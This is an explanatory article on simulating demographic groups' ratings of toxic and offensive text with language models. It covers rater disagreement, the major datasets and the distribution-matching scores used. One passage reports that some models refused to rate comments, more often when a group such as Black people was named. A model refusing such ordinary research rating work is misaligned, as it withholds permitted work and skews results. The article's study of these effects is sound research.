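# Using language models to simulate how demographic groups rate harmful text

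## Why do groups of raters disagree about harmful text, and by how much?

A simulated rater is a language model that predicts how a particular person, or a member of a particular group, would judge a text. Research on simulated raters concentrates on harmful text, meaning social media comments and chatbot replies that readers may find toxic, offensive, hateful or unsafe. Platforms and AI developers need very large numbers of these judgements to train filters that hide abusive comments and to check how chatbots behave. They have usually paid human raters, often called "annotators" in the literature, to read and label the texts. Raters often disagree, and some of the disagreement is associated with age, race, religion or nationality. Recruiting enough people from every group is expensive, so researchers have tried naming a group in their instructions to a model and asking it to answer as a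 member of that group, a method usually called demographic prompting.

A language model is a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to predict the next word. The text it responds to is called the prompt. A base model has had only this training in prediction. An instruction-tuned model, like those behind chatbots, has also been trained to follow requests. Researchers who want a spread of answers instead of a single one need to handle the two kinds differently. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which compared 45 models with human survey and experimental responses, took a base model's spread directly from the probabilities it gave to each answer option, and asked instruction-tuned models to write out the percentages.

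Demographic groups differ somewhat in how they rate harmful text, but people within a group differ much more. Naming a group can therefore give a model some useful information about ratings, but a single answer per group would leave out most of the disagreement.

### How a comment gets its label

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the largest labelling exercises. The team gathered comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan and recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant rated 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and was paid a dollar for about 13 minutes' work. The team chose the word "toxic" over "hateful" after a pilot in which people understood "hateful" narrowly, as insults or attacks on identity,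 but took "toxic" to also cover threats and remarks that added nothing to the discussion.

To decide how many people should rate each comment, the researchers ran another pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. They measured how many ratings it took for the running average to settle close to its final value. Two ratings were enough for 37% of the comments and five were enough for 78%, so they collected five per comment. That is a sensible rule for estimating a general average, but it does little for small groups. About 16% of the participants identified as LGBTQ+, so if raters are assigned at random, about 40% of five-person panels will include no LGBTQ+ rater.

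The last step is usually to reduce the ratings to one label by taking the majority vote, average or median. Suppose three raters find a comment not at all toxic and two find it extremely toxic. The median is "not at all toxic", the same label a harmless comment would get. Splits that extreme are very rare in the data of Kumar and colleagues, but milder disagreement is the norm. All five raters gave the same answer for only 15% of comments. Of the comments with a median of "not at all toxic", only 28% got that rating from all five raters. For the other 72%, at least one rater saw some toxicity, which the final label leaves out.

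Researchers long treated disagreement between raters as error. They measured quality by agreement, and trained or replaced raters until agreement rose. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, object that this assumes a correct answer, and a question about offensiveness may not have one. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, draw on measurement theory to point out that several raters can reliably agree on a biased assessment. They want each rater to be self-consistent, and they expect a strict rater and a lenient one to rate the same comment differently.

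*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) compared a trust-and-safety expert's labels for chatbot conversations with the majority vote of a diverse crowd. The two differed on 34% of conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert rated the conversation unsafe and the crowd rated it safe; the reverse happened in only 4% of all conversations. The team describes differences among raters as "diversity", where others use "bias", because differences within a population may be exactly what a safety test should detect.

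Some disagreement is error. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish mistakes about the task from vague instructions and differences in values, and they found signs of all three in DICES. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of something vile the user had said, although the question was only about the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which the instructions didn't clearly address. Aroyo and colleagues had already removed 19 of 123 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, and they acknowledge that more work is needed to tell sincere disagreement from noise. A modest argument for keeping disagreement still holds, because anyone with the individual ratings can clean them as they see fit and compute a majority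 label later, but nobody can recover the ratings from the majority label.

### Five collections of ratings

Studies of simulated raters need datasets that keep each rating and record who gave it. Besides DICES and the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues, they often use three others: POPQUORN (Pei and Jurgens), Measuring Hate Speech (Kennedy and colleagues) and *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024). *D3CODE* extended the approach beyond the United States.

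| Collection | Source | Texts | Raters | Ratings per text | Scale | Recorded about raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN, offensiveness part | Pei and Jurgens | 1,500 Reddit comments | 262, US | 8.7 on average | 1 to 5 | gender, race, age, education, occupation |
| DICES-350 | Aroyo and colleagues | 350 chatbot conversations | 123, US (104 after quality checks) | every rater rated every text | safe, unsafe, unsure | gender, race, age, education |
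| DICES-990 | Aroyo and colleagues | 990 chatbot conversations | 173, US and India | 60 to 70 | safe, unsafe, unsure | country, gender, race, age |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Kennedy and colleagues | 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit | 11,143, US | about 4 | ten questions, combined into a continuous score | race, among other attributes |
| Toxicity data | Kumar and colleagues | 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan | 17,280, US | 5 | five points | gender, age, race, LGBTQ+ identity, religion, politics, education, parenthood, past harassment |
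| D3CODE | Davani and colleagues | 4,554 social media comments | 4,309 in 21 countries | at least 24 | five points | country and region, gender, age, socio-economic status, moral values |

POPQUORN also covers politeness, reading comprehension and email rewriting, with 45,000 annotations in total from 1,484 people whose mix of sex, age and race matches the US population. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) points out that POPQUORN was sampled specifically to study how raters' characteristics affect their answers, which makes it a natural choice for testing models. DICES collects the most detail on each text. Its raters read conversations in which people were trying to provoke a chatbot, then answered 16 or 24 questions about possible harms with yes, no or unsure. A single yes makes the overall rating "unsafe".

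Measuring Hate Speech works differently. Its raters never place a comment on one scale of hatefulness. They answer ten questions, which *Rating the Raters* (2026) lists: sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, status, attack or defence, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, and finally whether the comment is hate speech. A statistical model then combines the answers. For neighbouring answers k−1 and k to one question, it assumes

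log (pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

where pₖ is the probability that the rater picks answer k, θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ the difficulty of the question, α the rater's reluctance to give high marks, and τₖ the difficulty of that particular step on the scale. To estimate α, the researchers needed raters who had seen some of the same material, so each person's batch of 26 comments included six from a shared reference set. The 70 comments in that set have more than 200 annotations each, and they are the only part of the collection where the views of several groups on one comment are visible in any detail.

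In D3CODE, at least three raters from each of eight world regions read and rated every comment in English. Raters could answer that they did not understand a comment, and the researchers excluded those answers. Women chose that option about 5% of the time and men about 3%, so the exclusion removed a slightly larger share of women's responses than of men's.

POPQUORN, D3CODE and the toxicity data all favoured borderline comments, on which people were expected to disagree, and DICES consists of provocations, so none of these collections resembles ordinary website traffic. The 15% rate of unanimity therefore applies to contested material, and would surely be higher for comments drawn at random.

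### One rating in three parts

A simple equation helps to keep the kinds of disagreement apart. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, write the rating y that person j gives to text i as

yᵢⱼ = c(xᵢ) + δ(xᵢ, zⱼ) + εᵢⱼ

Here c is the baseline, the judgement that a broad pool of people would reach on text x. The second term, δ, is the group deviation, the amount by which people with the demographic profile z differ from that pool on this text. The residual ε is whatever remains for the individual, and it averages zero among people who share the profile. (This δ has nothing to do with the difficulty parameter in the hate speech model.)

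In an invented example, a large mixed pool of raters scores a comment about a football match, "That referee is a blind bloody clown," on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average of 2.0 is the baseline. Raters over sixty mind the swearing more and average 2.4, so their group deviation is +0.4. One of them, a retired docker who has shouted worse at matches himself, gives it a 1. His residual is −1.4, the difference between his rating and his group's average. His rating is therefore the sum of the three parts, 2.0 + 0.4 − 1.4 = 1.0.

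A group's deviation depends on the text as well as the group. If the comment had called the referee a liar without swearing, the over-sixties might have rated it as everyone else did. Adding a fixed correction for each group to every comment would therefore be a mistake. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), a study of race and ratings in the Measuring Hate Speech data, interprets its results similarly, as evidence of which cues in a text go with higher ratings among which raters, not of stable properties of racial groups.

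The variation that demographics don't explain includes slips and boredom, but also every lasting trait that the demographic form doesn't cover. The reluctance α in Measuring Hate Speech is one such trait, and moral outlook is another. Davani and colleagues gave their participants a 36-statement questionnaire on moral values and grouped them by their answers into six clusters, each with members from several regions. They attribute much of the regional variation in ratings to individual moral values, and warn that diversifying a rater pool by demographics alone can reduce people to their categories.

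### The size of the group differences

The average offensiveness rating in POPQUORN is 1.88. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports averages of 2.10 for Black raters, 1.91 for Asian raters and 1.87 for White raters, while men and women are nearly the same, at 1.88 and 1.89. These averages do not all cover the same comments. Only 1,003 of the 1,500 comments had a Black rater, and those might have been more offensive than the rest.

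A regression by Pei and Jurgens compares ratings of the same comment. Relative to Asian raters, Black raters score comments 0.18 points higher and White raters 0.10 lower, a gap of 0.29 between Black and White raters on a scale that spans four points. People aged 60 to 64 rate 0.31 higher than those aged 18 to 25. Neither education nor being a woman rather than a man makes a significant difference. The largest reported coefficient, −0.41 for Hispanic raters, is the least trustworthy. The regression accounts for differences between comments but not between people, so 50 ratings from one lenient participant count as 50 separate observations. Sun and colleagues also left Hispanic raters out of their own analysis because the labels were too sparse.

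Kumar and colleagues also estimated how each trait changes the odds that a rater calls a comment toxic, meaning "moderately toxic" or worse, with the other traits held constant. Identifying as LGBTQ+ multiplies the odds by 1.64, so if otherwise similar raters had a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic, an LGBTQ+ rater would have a chance of about 41%. Calling religion very important multiplies the odds by 1.84, having been the target of toxic content by 1.48, and belonging to a racial or ethnic minority by only 1.13. People who had only witnessed others being targeted were less likely to call a comment toxic (their odds were multiplied by 0.78), perhaps because they had grown used to such content.

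Both studies found hardly any difference between men and women, but their results on age differ. In POPQUORN, people over sixty found comments more offensive than younger people did. In the toxicity data, people over sixty did not stand out, and those under 35 were more likely to object. Both samples are American and both studies used five-point scales, but the comments came from different sources and the questions were worded differently. A model that had learned that older people take more offence would predict the age pattern in POPQUORN but not the one in the toxicity data.

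For three of the collections, Wang and colleagues measured how much of the variation among ratings of the same text each demographic attribute explained. No single attribute explained more than 6.2% of this variation in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES. D3CODE's higher figure is unsurprising, since its raters live in 21 countries. Combinations of attributes might explain more, but they would have to explain far more than 6% to come close to a full account of the disagreement.

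### Why a small difference can still matter

Group membership can explain only a small share of the variation in ratings even when the gap between groups is large enough for people to notice. If two equally large groups have averages 0.3 points apart, about the distance between Black and White raters in POPQUORN, and individuals within each group vary around their average with a standard deviation of one point, group membership explains just over 2% of the variation. The gap is still systematic, so it stays in the same direction however many people take part.

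Averaging ratings within a group makes the group's deviation easier to detect. The mean of n independent residuals has a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance for one person, while the group deviation stays the same. With one rater, a group deviation of 0.3 is hard to detect because individual residuals have a standard deviation of 1.0. Averaging 100 raters from the group reduces that standard deviation to 0.1, so the group deviation is clear. This matters because decisions about harmful text often rest on averages. If a platform hides every comment with an average rating of 3.0 or more, a comment that averages 2.9 overall but 3.2 among Black readers stays up, and individual quirks don't explain the difference.

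Overall averages can also conceal larger differences on particular texts. A group may rate a comment containing slang one point less harmful than everyone else does and a comment containing a coded insult one point more harmful, so that its average difference is zero. Averages can also hide how a group rates comments that attack it, because these make up only a fraction of any general collection. In DICES, Oesterling and colleagues found a conversation in which the user insisted that the Earth is flat and the chatbot replied with friendly talk about the wonders of nature. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more inclined to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot recommended tea for a cough, which college-educated raters judged unsafe and those with a high school education or less judged safe. Both conversations were picked because the groups split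 over them, so they show that such splits occur but not how often. The same study compared each group's pattern of judgements with that of the overall majority. The groups closest to the majority were largely those with the most members in the pool, as expected, since larger groups have more votes.

Measuring a group's deviation on a single text takes more raters than most collections have. POPQUORN often has only one Black rater for a comment, or none. That undermines one of its better-known findings, that White raters' averages correlate with the comments' original offensiveness scores at 0.66, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. Pei and Jurgens suspect that the original scores came mostly from White people. They may be right, but an average of one or two ratings is also much noisier than an average of five or six, which by itself lowers the correlation. Even DICES has only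 23 Black raters after the quality checks. If a third of them call a conversation unsafe, the standard error of that share is about ten percentage points.

### From the group to the person

Statisticians call it an ecological fallacy to draw a conclusion about one member of a group from the group's average. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much knowing raters' demographic groups helps predict their individual ratings. They reduced 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people from the toxicity data to toxic or non-toxic, then trained a small language model to predict each person's labels, with a separate output layer for every rater. A second version added layers shared by raters of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. For a third version, they kept the shared layers but shuffled the raters among the groups at random.

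The second version should have beaten the third if the real groups carried extra information, but it did not. On a score that runs to 100 and weights toxic and non-toxic labels equally, predictions for women scored 62.3 with the real gender groups and 62.4 with the shuffled ones, while predictions for men scored 67.7 and 67.6. No difference for any attribute was statistically significant.

The test is demanding because the model had already learned from each person's own ratings, at least 20 of them in the full sample, so gender could add only information that those ratings lacked. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group averages can serve as a starting guess when only a rater's group is known. They also note that they tested attributes only one at a time and that the comments were not chosen to be about the groups in question.

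Knowing that two people share an age band or a race barely helps predict whether they will agree about a given comment. Across three collections of text, Wang and colleagues found that two raters of the same text agreed on whether it was offensive between 63% and 71% of the time. Pairs from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups. Group membership was also of limited use when Kumar and colleagues adjusted the cut-off of Perspective, a widely used toxicity filter from Google's Jigsaw unit. Setting the cut-off separately for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, compared with 86% when it was set for each person from their own ratings.

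## How is a model made to rate as a member of a group, and how is the result scored?

A rater's group is a weak predictor of that person's ratings, so a more modest goal for simulated raters is to match the ratings of the group as a whole. Researchers describe a member of the group to a language model, show it a text and a rating scale, and compare its answers with those of real raters. Each step involves choices, and for some texts, whether naming the group seems to help or hurt depends on how the answers are scored.

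### From survey respondents to raters

The method comes from opinion research. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) used OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 to stand in for respondents to American election surveys. For each real respondent, they wrote a short self-description from the survey record, with lines such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican." In their study of voting, the description covered up to ten facts, including age, gender, church attendance and party. They then added the words "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the model's probability for each candidate's name as the next word. They named the technique "silicon sampling".

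GPT-3 learned from internet text, and the people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters. Argyle and colleagues therefore took the mix of people from the survey and only the answers from the model:

P(V) = Σ_B P(V | B) · P(B)

Here V is a vote, B is a self-description, P(B) is how common such people are in the survey, and P(V | B) is the model's probability for the vote given the description. The estimate depends on P(V | B) being accurate, so the model's answers must vary with people's backgrounds as real answers do. The researchers call this property algorithmic fidelity.

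For 2016, GPT-3's average probability of a Trump vote was 0.43, while 48% of the respondents reported voting for him. When the researchers counted the more likely candidate as each simulated respondent's vote, 87% of the simulated votes matched the respondents' reported votes. The figure was 97% for strong partisans but only 62% for pure independents, which suggests that much of the accuracy came from party affiliation.

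Votes are much easier to predict from people's recorded characteristics than ratings are. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, found that these characteristics explained 72% of the variation in the 2012 presidential vote, but only 3% in POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings and 11% in the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues. A model's success at predicting votes is therefore poor evidence that it can predict how groups rate a comment.

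Even for surveys, newer models reproduce people's answers imperfectly. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used GPT-5.4 to create 30 simulated respondents for each of 2,012 Singaporeans in the World Values Survey. The simulated averages were moderately close to the real ones, but the simulated answers varied less than the real ones. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a study of the European Social Survey in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, with large differences between questions.

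Two studies connect this work with the rating of harmful text. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models with 60 American demographic groups on 1,498 poll questions and introduced a score for how closely a model's distribution of answers matches a group's. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested demographic prompting with 17 models on seven labelled text datasets, four of them about toxicity or hate speech.

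### Choosing a profile and writing the prompt

A researcher first decides whom to simulate. One option is to copy the recorded profile of each real rater, so that every simulated rating has a human counterpart. Beck and colleagues could do this for only two of their seven collections. The other five had no information about raters, so they used the profiles of Kumar and colleagues' raters instead. Ratings simulated from borrowed profiles can be compared with the overall label, but not with the ratings of any group, because the real raters' groups are unknown.

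The other option is to name only the group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, used gender, age, race and education, one or two at a time. Their categories allow 144 combinations of all four attributes, but eight or nine raters per text are too few to form a reference group for a White woman aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree. They also dropped categories with too few raters, including non-binary and Hispanic people. For the same reason, Hu and colleagues left intersectional profiles, which combine attributes, out of SimBench. Simulations are therefore hardest to check for the groups that are hardest to recruit.

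The next step is to write the profile into a prompt. Three forms are common:

| Form | Example | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| "You are" | "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White." | A rating given in the role |
| "How would they rate it?" | "How offensive does a White person think the following text is?" | An estimate of other people's rating |
| Interview | An interviewer asks the rater to introduce themselves, and the reply includes "I am White." | The same speaker's next answer |

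The "you are" and interview examples come from Occhipinti and colleagues, and the middle one from Sun and colleagues. Beck and colleagues used a longer version of the middle form, asking the model how a person of a given gender, race, age, education and political affiliation would rate the toxicity of a text. This form calls for perspective-taking, in which the model estimates how others would judge the text, whereas in the other two it judges the text as the person described. A person might well answer "Is this offensive?" and "Would your neighbours find this offensive?" differently, but researchers often treat the forms as interchangeable.

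Prompts can also indicate the group in several ways. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed the prompts in 47 papers and found plain descriptions ("a Hispanic woman"), labelled fields ("a person of gender female") and names that only hint at a group ("Ms. Garcia"). Wording can change the results considerably, so a finding from one prompt may not hold when the same model is given another.

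The profile is followed by the text, the question and the scale, ideally in the words that the human raters saw. Occhipinti and colleagues asked how offensive a Reddit comment was, with five options, lettered A to E, from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". The prompt ended with an opening bracket, so that the natural continuation was a letter. They then ran the same prompt without the profile to get the unconditioned model's rating. Only the profile changed, so any difference between the two answers is due to it.

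Finally, researchers combine the answers. Beck and colleagues took a majority vote over the simulated raters of each text. To preserve disagreement between raters, researchers can instead count how many simulated members of a group choose each option, or obtain the group's whole distribution of answers at once. They can then combine the groups, weighting each by its share of the population. If 20% of one group and 40% of another call a comment offensive, and the groups make up 80% and 20% of the population, the combined share who call it offensive is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%.

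Simulating raters is appealing partly because it costs less than paying people. Kumar and colleagues paid their raters five cents per rating. Lam and colleagues put 27 survey questions into one prompt and paid about half a cent for all the answers, or roughly a fiftieth of a cent each. Asking the questions separately doubled the cost and did not make the answers more faithful.

### Three ways to obtain a distribution

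A group's ratings form a distribution, the share of raters who choose each point on the scale. There are three main ways to get such a distribution from a model, and they can give very different results for the same model and prompt.

**Answer-token probabilities.** Before a model produces a word, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers read off the probabilities of the answer letters and rescale them to add up to one:

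pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

where ℓₖ is the logarithm of the probability of letter k. If the letters A to E have probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, their total is 0.50 and A's share becomes 60%. This takes a single run of the model and involves no sampling noise.

Training a model to follow instructions tends to concentrate its probability on one or two options. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) demonstrated this problem in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* by telling a model a biased coin's chance of heads and asking it to simulate a flip. The model's probabilities for the tokens "H" and "T" were far from the chances in the prompt. Its answers were much closer when the researchers asked for 30 flips in a row or for the percentages themselves.

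The first token may also differ from the answer the model would go on to write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found such mismatches on 66% of survey questions with the smallest Llama 2 chat model (7 billion parameters) and on 13% with the 70-billion version. Some replies opened with a pleasantry such as "Sure", and others were refusals. Rescaling hides refusals, because the formula produces a complete set of ratings even if the letters hold only 1% of the probability between them. The Llama 2 models are old, and a prompt that ends where the letter belongs avoids much of the problem. Occhipinti and colleagues checked that the five letters held at least 96.7% of the probability in all 23 of their models, but they did not compare the results with freely written answers.

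**Repeated sampling.** Researchers can ask the same question many times and count the answers. This resembles a poll and works with models whose probabilities are not public. But if the model replies with a letter straight away, the counts only estimate the token probabilities, so they are also too concentrated on the likeliest answers, with added noise. With ten draws, the estimate of a true 50% share has a standard error of 16 percentage points. The results also depend on the temperature setting, which controls how random the draws are. At a temperature of 1, the draws follow the model's probabilities, but at 0.7, the likelier of two options is drawn about 77% of the time if its probability is 70%. Meister and colleagues used a variant that asks for a string of 30 answers in one reply.

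The simplest approach is to ask the model what percentage of the group would choose each option. *Bridging the Gap* (2025), for example, had models give separate probabilities for "hate" and "not hate", which consistently added up to one.

Stated percentages have matched human distributions best in most comparisons. Meister and colleagues measured the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change to make two distributions equal. On political opinions, global attitudes and book preferences, GPT-4's average distance from the real groups was 0.23 with stated percentages, 0.28 with a string of 30 answers and 0.55 with token probabilities. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.36, so whether GPT-4 beat that baseline depended on how its answer was read. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) adopted stated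 percentages because of these results.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found much the same for hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. They tested models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, including some from the Llama and DeepSeek-R1 families. On texts that divided the human raters, percentages stated by the models came closer to the real split than ten repeated samples did in 118 of 120 comparisons. Sampling usually did better at predicting the majority label. The comparison was a little uneven, though, because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label, which encourages the model to give the majority answer in every sample.

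When a model estimates a percentage for a group, it doesn't simulate individual members. The estimate is enough for a platform that wants to know what share of older readers would object to a comment. But a researcher studying types of rater would also need to know whether the same people object to different comments, which the percentages don't show.

### The scores

The simplest score is the absolute error, the distance between the model's rating and the group's average rating. Sun and colleagues used it with POPQUORN. Their models answered in whole numbers, so for a group average of 2.5 even the best possible answer would be off by half a point. Some models, especially GPT-3.5 and Tulu 2, also refused to answer at times, and did so more often when the prompt named certain groups, such as Black people. If those refusals were mostly for the most offensive comments, the remaining ratings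 would misrepresent how well the model simulated that group.

Hu and Collier compared predictions with the ratings of individual people. One of their measures was Cohen's kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate that chance alone would produce, given how often each side uses each label. A model that calls every comment harmless agrees 80% of the time with a rater who calls 80% of them harmless, but pₑ is also 80%, so κ is zero. Kappa in this basic form treats a miss by one point like a miss by four. Its ceiling is also well below 1 for subjective ratings. If half of a group picks one option and half another, a single answer for the whole group can match only half of its members.

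Under mode accuracy, the model gets credit for a text if its most probable option is also the one the group chose most often. A tie among the humans counts in the model's favour.

None of these scores covers the whole distribution. Total variation distance does, but it ignores the order of the scale. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a question that everyone answers with "a great deal". A model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" and one that puts it all on "not at all" have the same total variation distance from the humans, though the first is obviously closer. They therefore used the earth mover's distance (EMD), also called the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a row of piles of earth, the EMD is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where work is the amount moved times the number of steps. For a scale with K points it is

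EMD(p, q) = Σₖ | Pₖ − Qₖ |, for k = 1 to K − 1

where Pₖ and Qₖ are the shares of ratings at point k or below in the two distributions. The largest possible value is K − 1, when everyone in one distribution is at the bottom of the scale and everyone in the other is at the top. Dividing by that maximum gives the alignment score:

s(p, q) = 1 − EMD(p, q) / (K − 1)

The score s runs from 0, when the two distributions are at opposite ends of the scale, to 1, when they are identical. On a five-point scale, a difference of 0.05 in s is equivalent to moving a fifth of the ratings by one point.

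Occhipinti and colleagues define the conditioning effect as the change in this score when the prompt names the group:

Δs = s(with the group named) − s(with no group named)

Both terms use the same human ratings. A positive Δs means that the profile moved the model's distribution closer to the group's.

### One comment worked by hand

Occhipinti and colleagues illustrate the scores with a POPQUORN comment whose writer swears, hopes that certain laws won't last, and wants religious old politicians to stop telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated the comment. The researchers used Llama 70B as the model and took its ratings from its token probabilities.

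| | A (not offensive at all) | B | C | D | E (very offensive) | Average, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| Model, no group named | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 3.47 |
| Model, man profile | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 2.45 |
| Model, woman profile | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.20 |

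The men and the women have the same average rating, but the women's ratings are more spread out, which the average doesn't show. Each man chose one of two neighbouring options. Two of the women saw nothing offensive in the comment, one gave a rating in the middle and one found it very offensive.

The EMD is the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' running totals, with the shares added up from the left. For the man profile the running totals are 0.12, 0.58, 0.86 and 0.99, and for the real men they are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1. The gaps are 0.12, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.01, which add up to 0.35, so s = 1 − 0.35/4 = 0.9125. For the woman profile the running totals are 0.84, 0.97, 0.99 and 1, and for the real women they are 0.50, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.75. These gaps add up to 1.30, so s = 0.675. The same calculation for the unconditioned model gives an EMD of 0.97 from the men and 1.45 from the women.

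| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the average, no group named | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Error in the average, group named | 0.05 | 1.30 |
| Top choice matches, no group named | no | no |
| Top choice matches, group named | yes | yes |
| s, no group named | 0.7575 | 0.6375 |
| s, group named | 0.9125 | 0.6750 |
| Δs | +0.155 | +0.0375 |

Naming the group in the prompt improves every score for the men, but the scores for the women conflict. The top choice becomes correct and s rises slightly, but the error in the average grows by a third of a point. With no group named, the model rated the comment too offensive. The woman profile moved the model's average rating past the women's average and almost to the bottom of the scale. Δs is still positive because the unconditioned model put almost no probability on either end of the scale, where three of the four women's ratings were, while the woman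 profile puts more on the bottom, where two of them were. A researcher who reported only one of these scores could conclude that naming the group had helped or had hurt, depending on which one.

### What can mislead

Four raters are too few for a reliable reference. If one of the two women who chose "not offensive at all" had chosen the next option up, the woman profile's score would fall to 0.6125 and the unconditioned model's would rise to 0.70. Δs would change from +0.0375 to −0.0875, reversing the result. Averaging over many texts removes most of this noise, but not all of its effects.

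Even for a perfect model, s depends on how many people rated each text. For example, if 50% of a group would rate a comment 1, 20% would rate it 2, and 15%, 10% and 5% would rate it 3, 4 and 5, a model that predicts exactly these percentages scores about 0.88 on average against panels of six raters from the group. It scores only about 0.68 against single raters, because a single rating puts 100% on one value. POPQUORN has far fewer Black raters than White raters per comment, so part of any gap in s between the two groups is due to the number of raters recruited from each.

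Occhipinti and colleagues dealt with this by keeping one random rating per group for each text, recomputing the scores, and averaging over 20 such draws. This makes scores comparable between groups, but it distorts comparisons between models, because s favours confident guesses over accurate distributions when there are very few reference ratings. In the invented group, a crude model that always answers 1 scores 0.75 on average, however many raters are on the panel. That is worse than the perfect model's score against six raters, but better than its score against single raters.

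When the reference ratings are more spread out, the score favours spread-out predictions instead. A prediction that gives each of the five options 20% contains no information, but it scores 0.85 against the four women in the worked example, well above the woman profile's 0.675. This matters most when comparing base models with instruction-tuned ones. On a measure of spread from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (perfectly even), the base models in Occhipinti and colleagues' study averaged 0.92 and the instruction-tuned ones 0.27.

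There are two common remedies. Mode accuracy depends only on the top choice, so a model gains nothing by spreading its probability. Alternatively, the uniform guess can serve as the zero point, as in SimBench, where Hu and colleagues use total variation distance (TVD):

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(human, model) / TVD(human, uniform))

A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform one scores 0. In practice, the divisor is the average for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when human opinion is evenly spread. On this scale, the man profile scores 57 and the woman profile scores −20, which is worse than a uniform prediction and hard to tell from an s of 0.675.

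Researchers can also run these tests in many ways. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four choices in simulated surveys: the model, the temperature or amount of reasoning, the amount of demographic detail, and the method of sampling from the answer scale. Three options for each would give 81 versions of one study. A researcher who tried several and reported only the best result would overstate how well the method works, even without meaning to.

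An average over groups can hide losses for some of them. In the study by Occhipinti and colleagues, the average Δs of instruction-tuned models was close to zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. The average also depends on how the groups are weighted. Suppose that naming the group raises s by 0.02 for White raters, who supply 80% of the ratings, and lowers it by 0.05 for everyone else. Averaged over all ratings, s rises by 0.006. If the two groups count equally, it falls by 0.015.

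## Whose ratings does a model reproduce, with and without a named group?

When a prompt names no group, language models tend to rate offensive text a little more like White Americans than like Black Americans. In a test of 23 models, naming a group usually brought base models closer to that group's ratings, but it moved instruction-tuned models further from the ratings of Black people and women. This seems to be mainly because the instruction-tuned models already tended to rate comments as too offensive overall, and naming these groups pushed their ratings higher still.

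### Whom models resemble by default

Sun and colleagues had nine models rate POPQUORN's Reddit comments and work emails without naming a group. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and seven open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On both offensiveness and politeness, all nine models' ratings were closer to the average rating of White raters than to that of Black or Asian raters. Gender made almost no difference on offensiveness. On politeness, most models' ratings were closer to women's than to men's, and the larger model in both the GPT and Tulu 2 families showed the stronger gender bias.

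Part of the racial gap comes from the data, because POPQUORN often has only one Black rater for a comment. Suppose individual ratings vary around their group's true average with a standard deviation of one point. A model that predicts both groups' true averages perfectly will still miss the average of six White ratings by about 0.33 points and a single Black rating by about 0.80. An unbiased model would therefore look closer to White raters.

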